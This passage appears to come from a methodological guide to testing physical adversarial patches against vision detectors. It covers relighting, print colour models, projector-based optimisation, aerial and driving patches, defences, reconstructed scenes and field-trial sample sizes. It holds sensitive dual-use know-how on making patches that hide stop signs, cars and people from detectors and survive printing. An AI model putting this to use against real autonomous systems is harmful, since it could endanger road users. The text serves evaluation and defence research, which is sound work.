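In a REAP photograph, the light has reduced the sign's contrast before the program adds the patch. A patch pasted without relighting keeps its full contrast, which is 1/α times the contrast that would match its surroundings, or 3.2 times on the shaded stop sign, where α = 0.31. Leaving out the relighting step therefore makes the patch seem to glow and doesn't simulate a change of light.

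The attacks also differ in how much they can change each pixel. Kurakin and colleagues limited the change to 16 grey levels, whereas a patch can use the full range from black to white, so it can lose much more contrast when the scene is dull.

A tester can check this explanation by rendering a patch with the right α and β, then lowering the contrast of the finished image. If the attack depends on the ratio between patch and scene, this should weaken it much less than relighting did. For the same reason, testers who paste patches into photographs should relight the patch before applying blur, noise or contrast changes to the whole image.

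### Pixel error and attack success

REAP consists of real photographs with patches rendered onto them. To test how realistic the rendered patches look, Hingun and colleagues photographed 11 signs in four scenes, with and without a printed patch, which gave 44 pairs. They then rendered the patch onto each photograph of the bare sign and compared the result with the photograph of the printed patch. The error in the corners' positions was a third smaller with the perspective transform than with a shift and resize. With the best relighting method, the typical error in pixel values was 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 28 grey levels, which is about a third of the 80 levels that the patch spans on the shaded stop sign. The error on new photographs may be slightly larger, because the researchers chose the 20% cut-off by trying several values on the same 44 pairs.

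The paper compares only corners and pixel values and doesn't report whether any detector missed the photographed signs, so it gives no direct evidence that REAP's 39% is closer to the real success rate than the synthetic test's 73%. Detection results on the photographs might have settled this. With 44 independent pairs, the margin of error at 39% would be about 14 points, narrow enough to separate the two figures, although signs photographed in the same scene aren't fully independent.

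Two renderings with almost equally accurate pixel values can affect a detector differently. Colour transfer, an alternative relighting method, had an error only two grey levels larger than the standard method's, but under attack Faster R-CNN's detection score was 49.0 with colour transfer and 53.2 with the standard method.

The low success rates on REAP may also reflect weak attacks. The researchers optimised each patch on 50 images, then tested it on every sign in its class. When they made a separate patch for each sign, success against the hardened Faster R-CNN rose from 5.1% to 16.0%. Yuan and Zhang point out that the benchmark also can't show how one patch performs from different views of the same scene.

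### Patches under real light

*R-PGA* (2026) provides evidence that real light does more than scale the whole image. If scaling were its only effect, real light would affect attacks as little as a software contrast change does. The researchers put adversarial camouflage patterns on a 1:24 scale model car and took about 1,200 photographs per pattern in strong, normal and low light. The table shows how well the detector YOLOv3 found the car, where 1 is a perfect score and a lower score means a stronger attack.

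| Pattern | Strong light | Normal light | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| GCAC | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| ACTIVE | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| R-PGA | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

The plain car is the clean control, and its score hardly changed with the light, so the changes in the other rows reflect changes in how well the attacks worked. GCAC was about as strong as ACTIVE in normal light but lost most of its effect in low light, a difference that would not have shown up in tests under normal light alone. Sensor noise, colour tints, and highlights on the curved bodywork could all have contributed, and a single contrast setting reproduces none of them.

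Other studies found that attacks do better in dim light. *SwitchPatch* (2025) reports a higher success rate for its printed patch around 8 pm than around 2 pm. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, photographed printed patches at five light levels and found attacks weakened as the light increased. Glare may explain this, since it adds the same amount of light to the dark and bright parts of a print and so reduces its contrast.

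These results don't necessarily conflict with those for the model car, whose patterns also did worse in strong light than in normal light. "Low light" could mean a dim room in one study and a street after sunset in another. Reporting the light level in lux and the camera's exposure settings avoids this ambiguity.

### Colours that change in print

Printing changes a patch's colours even in good light. Liang, Li and Huang's printed patches, for example, came out about 30 grey levels darker than the files. A common precaution is to add a penalty, the non-printability score, while optimising the patch:

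NPS(P) = Σ min |p − c|

A printability penalty adds up the distance from each pixel colour in the patch to the nearest colour in a list of printable colours. It keeps the patch close to colours that the printer can produce, but it doesn't predict how those colours will look in a photograph.

*TRAP* (2026), which attacks models that control robots, instead measures how printing and photographing change colours. The researchers printed a board of reference colours, photographed it and trained a small neural network to turn each colour in the file into the colour the camera recorded. They apply this conversion to the patch before the perspective transform, so the optimisation works with realistic colours. Unlike REAP's α and β, the network can change red, green and blue by different amounts. The conversion fits one combination of printer, paper, camera and light, so changing any of them requires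 a new photograph of the board.

Uncorrected patches can lose most of their effect in print. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) optimised patches digitally for five objects: a model car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant. They used one attack against YOLOv3 and another against Faster R-CNN, both with a software library's default settings. They then printed the patches on an industrial printer costing about $35,000 and photographed them from half a metre away.

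The detectors' average confidence was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with the digital patch and 0.90 with the printed one. The printed patch lowered confidence by less than a quarter as much as the digital patch did. Many detection systems ignore any object with a confidence below 0.5. By that rule, the digital patches hid the object in two of the ten combinations of object and detector, and the printed patches hid it in none. The patches lost much of their effect when printed, but they were fairly weak even in digital form.

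Biton and colleagues also captured prints of three patches with a phone, a stereo camera and a dashboard camera, and compared the images with the original patches. On average, 99.3% of the pixels differed. That figure means little, because a difference of one grey level counts the same as a difference of 200. Even when the researchers photographed an unchanged scene every 30 seconds in constant light, 78% of the pixels differed from one picture to the next.

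The largest difference at any pixel is more informative. It averaged 221 grey levels between a patch and its print, and 75 between repeated photographs. The paper doesn't give a typical error per pixel, so its results can't be compared with REAP's 28 levels.

They also measured how much each patch changed the image of the bare object, using the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. The pasted patches averaged 19,061 and the printed ones 6,606, so pasting a patch changed the image almost three times as much as attaching a print of it, which supports the case for relighting.

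### Optimising a patch through the camera

Biton and colleagues conclude that an attacker must optimise the patch in the physical world to be sure of success. Their method, PAPLA, projects a patch onto the object, photographs the scene, uses the photograph to improve the patch and then projects it again. Each step therefore includes the real colours, light and camera noise. Xu and colleagues also optimised their attack physically, through a printer and phone, but they needed a new print for each step, whereas a projector can show a new version at once.

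The projected patches did much better than the printed ones. The table shows YOLOv3's confidence in each object, seen through one lens of the camera.

| Object | Printed patch | Projected patch |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Model car | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Potted plant | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Cup | 0.65 | 0.15 |

Outdoors, the method reduced another detector's confidence from 0.95 to zero for a parked car and from 0.95 to 0.39 for a stop sign.

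Optimising through the camera is only one possible reason for the improvement. The projector also changed the image about four times as much as the printed patches did, by the same measure. Biton and colleagues compared the projected patches with objects that had no light projected onto them. Adding a comparison with an equally bright plain square of projected light would have shown how much of the effect came from brightness alone.

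Brighter projectors appeared to work better. The median drop in confidence was 30% with a 6,000-lumen projector, 9% with 3,000 lumens and 7% with 1,800, although the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Surface colour also mattered, as projected patches hid white, light grey and yellow cups completely but reduced confidence by only 45% on a blue one. A blue surface absorbs much of the red and green light, so the patch loses contrast in those colours.

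The median drop in confidence shrank from 12.7% at 100 lux to 10.6% at 200 lux and 8.9% at 400 lux. But the researchers call the method robust to ambient light because the differences were not significant. The brightest setting, 400 lux, is ordinary office lighting, and daylight is often more than 10,000 lux, so these tests don't show whether the method would work in full sun.

Projection also requires a stationary object, a clear line of sight and a suitable surface. Biton and colleagues recommend printed patches for moving objects. For testing a printed attack, the most useful part of their method is the camera feedback, which a measured colour conversion can partly replace.

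### Aerial patches and simulated weather

Some digitally optimised patches still work well when printed. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) made patches to hide cars from an overhead camera. One type covers part of the roof, and the other is three strips on the ground around the car. They optimised the patches under random changes in size, rotation, brightness, contrast and noise, with a penalty for unprintable colours. They filmed printed patches in a side street from the tenth floor of a building, and in a car park from a drone at 60 metres.

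In the side street, the digital roof patch reduced the detector's confidence by 71% on average, and the printed ones reduced it by 66% to 80%, depending on the car, the light and whether the car was moving. The digital strips reduced it more, by 81%, but the printed strips reduced it by only 57% for a grey car and 25% for a white one. The strips may have lost more of their effect because they have to lie in the right place around the car, whereas a roof patch moves with it.

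The roof patches did worse in the car park. The digital version reduced confidence by 88%, while the printed version reduced it by 79% for a blue car in the shade, 49% for a grey car in the sun and 25% for a white car in the sun. Each car appeared in only one kind of light, so these differences could be due to the cars rather than the light. In the side street, where the grey and white cars each appeared in sun and shade, the white car's patch worked somewhat better in the shade and the grey car's patch worked equally well in both.

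Du and colleagues report no results for a printed control patch. In their digital tests, a random pattern on the roof reduced confidence by 29% in the street and 51% in the car park, so covering part of the roof may account for some of the printed patches' effect. The 25% reduction for the white car in the car park is smaller than the reduction from the random pattern in the digital tests.

They also tried adding simulated rain, snow, fog and changes of sunlight during optimisation. The patches optimised without weather reduced confidence more, even on test images with simulated weather. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, repeated the digital experiment and reached the same conclusion, but their detection scores support the opposite one. In the table, a larger drop in confidence or a lower detection score means a stronger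 attack. Without a patch, the detection score was 56.2 on plain images and 34.2 on images with simulated weather.

| Patch position | Weather in optimisation | Confidence drop, plain images | Detection score, plain images | Confidence drop, weather images | Detection score, weather images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | No | 72.6% | 6.0 | 64.1% | 7.1 |
| Roof | Yes | 53.8% | 4.1 | 54.4% | 6.4 |
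| Around the car | No | 85.5% | 7.5 | 78.0% | 9.5 |
| Around the car | Yes | 79.4% | 4.9 | 71.8% | 6.6 |
| Two sides | No | 67.4% | 10.9 | 62.4% | 13.5 |
| Two sides | Yes | 66.5% | 5.5 | 59.4% | 12.3 |

Adding simulated weather weakened the attack in all six comparisons when measured by confidence, but strengthened it in all six when measured by detection score. The two measures can disagree because the detection score also depends on false alarms and on how each box's confidence compares with the others'. Woo and Lee's conclusion that simulated weather doesn't help therefore depends on the choice of measure.

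The physical results in Woo and Lee's paper are identical to Du and colleagues' figures, which its table cites as the source, so the paper adds no independent evidence about printing. The finding that roof patches do better in print and surrounding strips do better in software is still based on the three cars from 2021.

### Driving patches and defences

In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report strong transfer from software to the real world. They optimised each patch against two detectors at once and varied its colours, angle and size. The digital evidence is solid. On a standard set of photographs, the detection score averaged over three detectors was 28 with their patch and 54 with a plain grey one.

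For the physical tests, the researchers photographed printed images and put printed patches on vehicles and people indoors and outdoors. They write that the attack "consistently achieves high attack success rates", but they give no rate, only example pictures showing that a printed patch can work.

*The Outline of Deception* reports a success rate of close to 80% on printed traffic signs when the attacker knew the model. The researchers printed the signs on A4 paper, so they were much smaller than real ones, and cropped the photographs before classifying them. The result supports the claim that the attack's colours survived printing and photography, but it is weak evidence of how well the attack would work on a full-sized sign in a street scene.

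Defences can also perform differently on photographs. Zheng and colleagues tested nine defences that find and remove patches or reduce their effect, first in software against 94 kinds of patch designed to hide people from detectors. The average score for detecting people was 31 without a defence and between 76 and 77 with the three best defences, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard. They then printed 30 of the patches and took 540 photographs with a phone at different distances, angles and light levels.

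Most of the defences that had done well in software also did well on the photographs, but PAD fell behind many of the others. It still found and removed the patches, so printing and light had not disguised the attack, but it often mistook people for patches and removed them too. The test had only 18 photographs per patch on average, which is too few to rank the defences for each kind of patch. Photographs of the same people without patches would show how often PAD removes people when there is no attack.

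## Combining simulation with rendered scenes, photographs and field trials

A practical test starts in software, where trying many patches and conditions takes little effort. A smaller selection then goes through stages that are more realistic but require more work, such as photography.

The table sets out five stages for testing a printed patch. The costs are rough estimates for a small team with about ten patches.

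| Stage | Cost | What it adds | Result that should stop or redirect the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sweeps of single transformations | Minutes to hours of computing | The strength at which each change weakens the attack | The model misreads many clean images at mild settings: check the code and the model |
| 2. Calibrated combinations | One or two days, mostly measuring the printer and camera | Realistic strengths, and interactions between changes | The simulated test chart doesn't match new photographs: recalibrate |
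| 3. Rendering into real or reconstructed scenes | Several days, and a few hundred photographs per scene | Distance, angle and surroundings | The patch does no better than a plain one where the system has to act: redesign it or stop |
| 4. Photographs in a controlled room | One or two weeks | A real print, lens and sensor | The photographs contradict the predictions: correct the simulation first |
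| 5. Small field trial | Several weeks, plus permission and safety measures | Sun, weather, movement and the complete system | The system misses clean objects, or the test endangers somebody: halt |

The meaning of an early failure depends on the claim being tested. If a patch fails under mild blur in the first stage, a researcher who wants to show that this patch works outdoors can stop there. A company that wants to show that blur protects its robot has to optimise a new patch with the blur applied and start again.

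The attacks that do best in the early stages shouldn't be the only ones tested further, because success on image files sometimes doesn't predict success in photographs. Jan, Messou and colleagues (2019), in *Connecting the Digital and Physical World*, compared several attacks on the same 102 images. Each attack targeted the label that Inception v3 rated least likely, with ε = 30.

| Attack | Files given the attacker's label | Photographs given the attacker's label |
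|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative | 100% | 0% |
| RP2, which adds photographs of the clean print to EOT | 100% | 55% |
| EOT | 100% | 78% |
| EOT with a learned print-and-camera model | 100% | 91% |

A tester who ranked these attacks on image files would have found a four-way tie. If the tester then photographs ten patches, two or three should be ones that did badly in simulation, because otherwise the tester won't find out whether the simulation rejects patches that would have worked.

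### Learned models of printing and photographing

The calibrated combinations in the second stage use formulas for blur, noise and tone, but a neural network can instead learn the whole change from examples. Jan and colleagues printed 200 ordinary images on an inkjet printer, photographed the prints with a phone and trained a network to turn each image file into an imitation of its photograph. They trained a second network to distinguish the imitations from real photographs, and trained the first to produce imitations that the second would misclassify. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the imitations scored 0.37 with 50 training pairs, 0.45 with 200 and 0.46 with 300, so going beyond 200 pairs brought little improvement.

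To build an attack, the researchers passed an image through the network, optimised a perturbation on the result with EOT, and printed the sum. The other attacks started from the original file. The learned method therefore altered each picture twice, but ε measures only the perturbation. Printing the network's output without the perturbation would have shown how much the network's alteration contributed. That alteration is unlikely to explain the whole gain, since distortion alone would rarely produce the least likely label.

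An attack's success rate doesn't measure how accurately the network imitates a photograph. Attacks built with a different network, whose output looked more like the real photographs, succeeded 85% of the time instead of 91%, and attacks built from the real photographs succeeded 84% of the time. With 102 images per method, chance could explain these differences, but they don't show that a more faithful imitation produces a stronger attack. Jan and colleagues used the network only to build attacks and don't report what success rate it would have predicted for the finished prints, so a tester who wants to use such a network for prediction has to check its predictions separately.

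Success rates depended on the printer and phone as well as the method. Printing the same images on a laser printer raised the learned method's success rate from 91% to 97% and plain EOT's from 78% to 91%. Changing the printer helped EOT as much as adding the network had. A second phone made little difference to the learned method but lowered EOT's rate to 68%.

A simpler option is to model only the colour changes. *TRAP* did this for robots, and *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021) did it for stickers meant to fool face recognition. In the latter, the sticker's image file and a photograph of the printed sticker typically differed by about 31 grey levels, and the colour model reduced this to about 21. The remaining error is partly due to blur, which the model can't reproduce because it converts each pixel separately.

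### Photographs retaken under varied light and camera settings

Recaptured datasets consist of existing images that researchers have re-photographed under controlled conditions. A tester can use them to check a simulation of light and exposure without taking new photos. These datasets contain no adversarial examples, so they can only show whether the simulation causes about as many errors on clean images as a real camera does.

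The first of them, ImageNet-ES, also provides a design that a tester can copy. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* describes a screen, a camera and two ceiling lamps in a completely dark room, all controlled by one computer. The computer waited one second after changing a camera setting, seven after switching the lamps and ten after changing the picture. It used a reference image to locate the picture in each photograph, and three people checked the results. Showing adversarial images on the same screen would turn this into an automated attack test.

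Camera settings had a large effect on accuracy. ResNet-50 correctly classified 86% of the original images, an average of 50% of the photographs taken with manual settings, and 32% of those taken with automatic exposure. Switching the lamps on or off while keeping the camera settings fixed changed some models' accuracy by up to 18 percentage points. A test that uses a phone's automatic exposure may therefore mix the attack's effect with that of the exposure.

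A screen produces its own light, so the lamps affect it less than they would a print. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025) addressed this with ImageNet-ES Diverse, the successor dataset, which uses photographed prints. It covers 1,000 images, each photographed 32 times under each of six kinds of light.

### Synthetic scores and ordinary errors

A model that handles synthetic blur and noise well may not handle new photographs any better than other models. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 classifiers under 213 conditions. Some conditions were synthetic, such as noise and blur. Others were natural shifts, which used unaltered photographs that differed from the standard test set, such as images collected later or taken from video.

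More accurate classifiers usually do better on any new set of photographs, so the researchers adjusted for this. They defined a model's effective robustness as

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

where acc₁ is its accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the new photographs, and β(acc₁) is the accuracy that ordinary models with the same standard score reach there. If such models typically reach 64% and this one reaches 66%, its effective robustness is 2 points. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic changes was at most weakly predictive of robustness to natural ones.

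The natural photographs contained no adversarial patterns, so this result covers only ordinary errors and doesn't show how well a blur test predicts whether an attack survives. It still matters for the clean control, because if a simulation gets ordinary errors wrong, the estimate of how many errors the attack added will also be wrong.

Later evidence is more mixed. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* reports a strong overall correlation of 0.759, not adjusted for accuracy in good conditions, but the correlation varied by condition. It was 0.867 between synthetic and real snow, 0.349 for fog, and only 0.270 between synthetic brightness changes and real night scenes. A brightness sweep is therefore a poor substitute for a night test, even for ranking models.

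The ImageNet-ES paper trained a single classifier, ResNet-50, in different ways and measured its accuracy on synthetic corruptions (ImageNet-C) and on the paper's own photographs.

| Training images | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|
| Cropped, resized and flipped | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| The same, plus simple colour changes | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| The same, plus strong synthetic changes | 57.4% | 49.1% |
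| Cropped, resized and flipped, half of them replaced by real recaptured photographs | 51.8% | 55.8% |

Adding the strong synthetic changes raised the synthetic score by almost 6 points, while accuracy on photographs fell by 1.3 points, a drop small enough to be chance. Training on recaptured photographs helped with other recaptured photographs, but both came from the same test set-up, so some of that gain may be specific to its screen and camera.

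### Mapping where a patch works in a reconstructed scene

AdvScene, which Yuan and Zhang published in May 2026, covers fewer places than *REAP* but can show each from many viewpoints. It works in four steps:

1. Photograph a real scene from many positions and reconstruct it with 3D Gaussian splatting. This method represents the scene as a cloud of small, semi-transparent coloured blobs, and adjusts them until views rendered from the cloud match the photographs.
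2. Choose one view, called the anchor view, and optimise an ordinary flat patch for it.
3. Attach the patch to the object in the reconstruction. The program recolours the blobs already on the object's surface and adds smaller ones to carry the fine pattern. It keeps the new blobs close to the surface and penalises changes elsewhere in the scene.
4. Move a virtual camera through the scene, render what it would see and give the images to the model.

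The added blobs are needed to show the detail of an adversarial pattern. Without them, the average error in the patch area rose from 0.127 to 0.333 because the original blobs were too coarse.

Yuan and Zhang varied nine quantities, including the camera's distance, height, direction and zoom. They used 91 values of each and three noisy versions of every view, which gave 2,457 images per scene. They call the set of conditions in which the patch works the patch's operational envelope. For untargeted attacks, they subtracted the error rate in the same views without a patch.

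The researchers applied the method to 59 scenes built around single objects and 28 driving scenes. Targeted patches worked best near the anchor view and lost much of their effect as the camera moved away. In the driving scenes the envelopes were lopsided, because a car passes a roadside sign on one side only. Patches also transferred badly between scenes. For example, a patch made for one book and moved to a book in another scene produced the attacker's label little more often than no patch did. A tester should therefore reconstruct the place named in the claim, or several places if the claim is general.

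Yuan and Zhang acknowledge that the renderings leave out changing light, shadows, weather, motion blur and printing faults. Someone testing the delivery robot from the earlier example could use the reconstruction to find the distances and angles at which a patch hides a sign, then add measured blur and noise to those views.

### Photographs in a controlled room

In a controlled room, testers can repeat the same view with different patches. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) designed such a protocol for patches that hide people from detectors. They object to success rates from video of people walking about, because pose, clothing, light and the position of the patch vary between recordings.

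The researchers replaced the people with life-sized cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities and put a flat screen in front of each to show one patch after another in the same position. They filmed this setup under controlled light from 2 to 9 metres away, and from angles up to 45° to either side and 20° up or down. As controls, they showed a black screen and a patch of random noise. For each frame they took the detector's highest score for a person, then averaged the scores for each patch.

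One study compared AdvPatch, a well-known patch from 2019, with two new patches made of small areas of uniform colour, which should lose less detail when the patch appears small. In the digital test, YOLOv2's detection scores were 92.2 with random noise, 25.0 with AdvPatch, and 22.2 and 16.3 with the new patches. A lower score means a stronger attack. In the indoor physical test, the new patches also did better than AdvPatch at most distances and angles, so the digital ranking broadly held.

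The size of the effect was much less regular. Attacks generally weakened with distance, but the curves contained large spikes that the researchers couldn't explain. The detector's confidence also fell for the cut-outs with no patch or with random noise as the camera moved away, so scores for the adversarial patches alone would have been misleading. An average score of 0.5 could mean that the detector scored every frame near 0.5, or that it scored half of them near 1 and the rest near 0. Reporting the share of frames below the detector's threshold would distinguish the two.

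The screen makes the comparison between patches fair, but it doesn't test printing, and its brightness doesn't depend on the room's lighting. A tester can use it to compare many patches, then print a few and repeat some of the positions with the prints. Jan and colleagues used a set-up that suits this second step. They put each of their prints on a remote-controlled turntable and photographed it at 15° steps from −60° to 60°. At 45°, the learned method still produced the attacker's label in 62% of photographs, compared with 33% for plain EOT.

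Bagley and colleagues also tried their patches in the room on detectors the patches weren't built for. They left out the results because the transfer was "not good enough to be reported". They should have published the numbers, because that failure is one of the study's most useful findings for anyone judging the risk from an attacker who doesn't know the model.

### Predicting the photographs before taking them

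Adjusting a simulation until it matches existing photographs doesn't show that it can predict new ones. To check that, the tester should:

1. Fix the simulation, the patches and the camera positions.
2. Write down the predicted success rate for each condition, for the adversarial patch and for a plain one.
3. Take the photographs and calculate the same rates.
4. Compare the levels, using the average difference between predicted and measured rates.
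5. Compare the rankings, using a rank correlation across patches or conditions.
6. If the simulation needs changes, test the new version on new photographs.

Yuan and Zhang's physical test shows why both comparisons are necessary. They printed one patch for each of seven objects, including three road signs, a laptop and a book, and took about 305 photographs per scene. They then rendered each view twice, once with AdvScene and once by warping the flat patch and pasting it into the image. The table shows how often a vision transformer predicted the attacker's label.

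| Distance | Angle | Photographs | AdvScene | Pasted patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 0–15° | 62.6% | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 31.7% | 57.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 0.0% | 59.9% |
| 1–3 m | 0–15° | 60.7% | 63.7% | 44.5% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 53.4% | 47.2% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Over 3 m | 0–15° | 24.7% | 42.2% | 13.9% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2% | 34.8% | 8.3% |
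| All | All | 45.3% | 46.0% | 51.7% |

Yuan and Zhang report overall agreement of 99.30% for AdvScene and 93.54% for the pasted patch, calculated as 100% minus the difference in the bottom row. These figures overstate both methods' accuracy because overestimates in some conditions cancel underestimates in others. Averaged over the eight conditions, AdvScene was off by 6.3 percentage points and the pasted patch by 19.0. Guessing 45.3% for every condition would have been off by 20.5 points, only slightly worse than the pasted patch.

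The rankings differ even more. The rank correlation with the photographs is 0.86 for AdvScene and 0.07 for the pasted patch.

AdvScene did worse beyond 3 metres, where it overestimated success by 15 to 17 points and the pasted patch came closer to the photographs. Yuan and Zhang suggest that errors in the reconstruction and camera position matter more when the object covers few pixels. They sensibly base their main conclusions on shorter distances, but they chose that limit after seeing these photographs. They also worked out the camera positions from the photographs before rendering the views, so the study compared matched views and did not test whether AdvScene can predict results in advance. New photographs of other objects would test AdvScene better, since the study used only seven patches and one model.

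A simulation that ranks patches correctly but gets their success rates wrong can still help to choose which patches to print. It can't support a claim like "this patch works 60% of the time". If the success rates are right on average but the ranking is wrong, the simulation may be adequate for estimating the overall success rate, but not for finding the most dangerous patch or viewpoint.

### How many field trials to run

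A small field trial can confirm a large effect or rule one out, but it can't measure small differences. To compare two success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of independent trials needed for each is approximately

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. For rates of 60% and 80%, n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.16) / 0.04, or about 80 trials per condition. Distinguishing 60% from 70% takes about 350 trials per condition. With 20 trials per condition, the chance of detecting the difference between 60% and 80% is below one in three.

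Testing both patches in the same positions can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose that in 24% of positions only the stronger patch works, in 4% only the weaker one works, and in the rest both give the same result. Their success rates still differ by 20 points, but about 53 positions are now enough, or 106 trials instead of 160.

As with the recordings of the vase, frames from one video don't count as separate trials. At a correlation of 0.9 between frames, a 300-frame clip carries about as much information as 1.1 independent trials. Neighbouring frames can still get different labels, and Taori and colleagues scored some of their video tests by the worst frame among about 20 neighbours. This method suits worst-case questions, but it still gives only one result per group of frames.

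For the delivery robot, a trial could be one complete approach to a sign, scored by whether the robot read it in time to act. The tester would remove and reattach the patch between trials and vary the place, the time of day and the print. Eighty approaches to the same sign on one afternoon would give a good estimate for that sign on that afternoon. A claim about patches in general also needs several independently made patches.

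Some field trials can stop early. If the simulation predicts a 60% success rate and the first 20 independent trials all fail, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is 14%. The simulation is then clearly wrong for these conditions, and the remaining trials would be better used to find out why. The tester should write down this stopping rule before the trials begin.

### What a report must state

For somebody else to repeat the test, a report has to include:

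- **The claim and the score:** whether any error counts or only the attacker's label, and which images or objects are in the denominator.
- **The model:** its version, input size and thresholds.
- **The attack:** the patch file at full resolution, its size or ε, the optimisation settings, the number of attempts, and what the attacker knew.
- **The simulation:** each transformation's formula, units, range and order, the image width at which it was applied, and the random seeds.
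- **The print:** printer, paper, resolution, colour settings and final size in centimetres.
- **The camera:** model, lens, focus, exposure, white balance, processing and file format.
- **The scene:** distances, angles, light in lux, and the number of separate placements.
- **The results:** counts for every condition, with the clean and plain-patch controls, discarded photographs, failed experiments and any predictions made in advance.

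Even careful papers leave some test conditions uncertain. Kurakin and colleagues name their printer, phone and print resolution, but they let the printer scale each page to fit the paper, so the resolution alone doesn't give the size of the printed images. Xu and colleagues describe their equipment in similar detail and say they held the phone by hand. They also report that their program didn't always crop the pictures exactly, and a misalignment of even one pixel can weaken a fine perturbation.

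Yuan and Zhang list the ranges they used for rotation, size, colour, noise and JPEG quality when optimising their patches, along with the number of steps and restarts. They also applied Gaussian blur but don't give its strength (σ) in the paper, so another team would have to guess it or find it in the code.
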